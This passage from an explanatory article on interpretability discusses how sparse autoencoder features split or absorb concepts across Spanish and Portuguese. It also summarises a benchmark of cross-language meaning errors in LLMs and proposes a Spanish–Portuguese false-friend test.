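An SAE may divide DINNER into several features, perhaps one for family meals and another for restaurants. If the Spanish sentences are mostly about families and the Portuguese ones about restaurants, the first feature will seem not to carry over to Portuguese. The SAE might also have separate features for dinner in Spanish and dinner in Portuguese, whose directions could be almost the same. In a related problem called absorption, a specialized feature fires in place of a general one. For example, a feature for Brazilian food could fire instead of DINNER on a sentence about a Brazilian dinner.

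*A is for Absorption (2024)* studied both problems with features that detect a word's first letter. Using two features instead of one clearly improved detection of words beginning with L, which suggests that the SAE had split that property, but it made little difference for N. *Tree SAE (2026)* counts a property as split when adding another feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Absorption was more common in SAEs that had more features or allowed fewer of them to be active at once.

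The investigator can use the same approach to choose a small group of DINNER features from Spanish sentences, but must then count how often at least one fires in each of the four cells. If a group of three raises the rate on "jantar" from 70% to 84% and the rate on Portuguese "cena" only from 15% to 18%, the single feature was missing some of the shared meaning. If both rates instead rise by 14 points, the group is just less selective than the single feature.

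Steering may also need the whole group of related features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (2026)* found that using only the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice, and that adding related split features could help.

Features can also be too broad. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that features from a large SAE often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. No SAE size gives a definitive list of a model's concepts, so the investigator should repeat the test with at least one other SAE.

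### Checking what the model writes

A feature that sometimes fires on the wrong "cena" does not necessarily cause mistakes in what a model writes. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, measured mistakes in models' writing. They took the 100 English words with the most meanings in WordNet and had GPT-4o translate each one into nine languages. In each language, they then asked 16 models for five distinct meanings of each translated word, with three example sentences per meaning.

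Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers with dictionary entries, and the spilling rate is the percentage of meanings it rejected. For example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that French "cravate" (necktie) could also mean a cord for pulling a saddle, a mistake that probably comes from English "tie".

Average rates ranged from 20% for Apertus-70B to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B. Portuguese, French and Italian averaged 19 to 21% across the models, but Spanish averaged 41%. The rate for Spanish was at least 11 percentage points higher than for Portuguese in every model.

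The high Spanish spilling rate does not show that the models know Spanish less well. If the dictionary lists only three meanings for a Spanish word, a model that gives all three and then has to invent two more gets a spilling rate of 40%. The two languages also had different dictionaries, and Badanin and colleagues mention dictionary coverage as one possible reason for the high Spanish rate. The scores are better for comparing models within a language, since four judge models ranked the models almost identically. Individual verdicts are less reliable, because the main judge agreed with native speakers only 77% of the time.

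The rate counts every kind of wrong meaning. To estimate how many came from English, Badanin and colleagues translated the rejected meanings from Llama models into English and checked them against an English dictionary. About 70% matched a dictionary meaning. This probably overstates the influence of English, because the English words were chosen for having many meanings, so some wrong answers would match one by chance.

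The benchmark therefore measures spillover mainly from English, though Badanin and colleagues plan to study languages that are closely related or share a script. A Spanish–Portuguese version could work as follows:

1. Choose Portuguese false friends such as "polvo" (octopus), and ask the model in Portuguese for as many meanings as a Portuguese dictionary lists.
2. Check each wrong meaning against the Spanish lookalike, which in this case means "dust".
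3. Check the same wrong meanings against randomly chosen Spanish words, to see how many match by chance.
4. Exclude words for which English could cause the same mistake. Portuguese "salsa" means parsley, and a model that defines it as a sauce could be drawing on Spanish or English.

Suppose the model gives 300 meanings for 100 words, and 60 are wrong. If 36 of those match the Spanish lookalike and three match a random Spanish word, about 33 of the 300 meanings (11%) are probably spillover from Spanish. The investigator should also run the test in the other direction, because *Thank You, Stingray* (Badanin et al.) reports that models' answers tended toward the meaning from the language with more training data.

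Defining a word is different from using it, so in a second task the investigator could describe an evening meal in Portuguese, ask the model for the word, and count how often it answers with the Spanish "cena". The investigator can then compare these mistakes with the firing rates. If the Spanish features fire most on the false friends that the model gets wrong, suppressing those features should reduce the mistakes.
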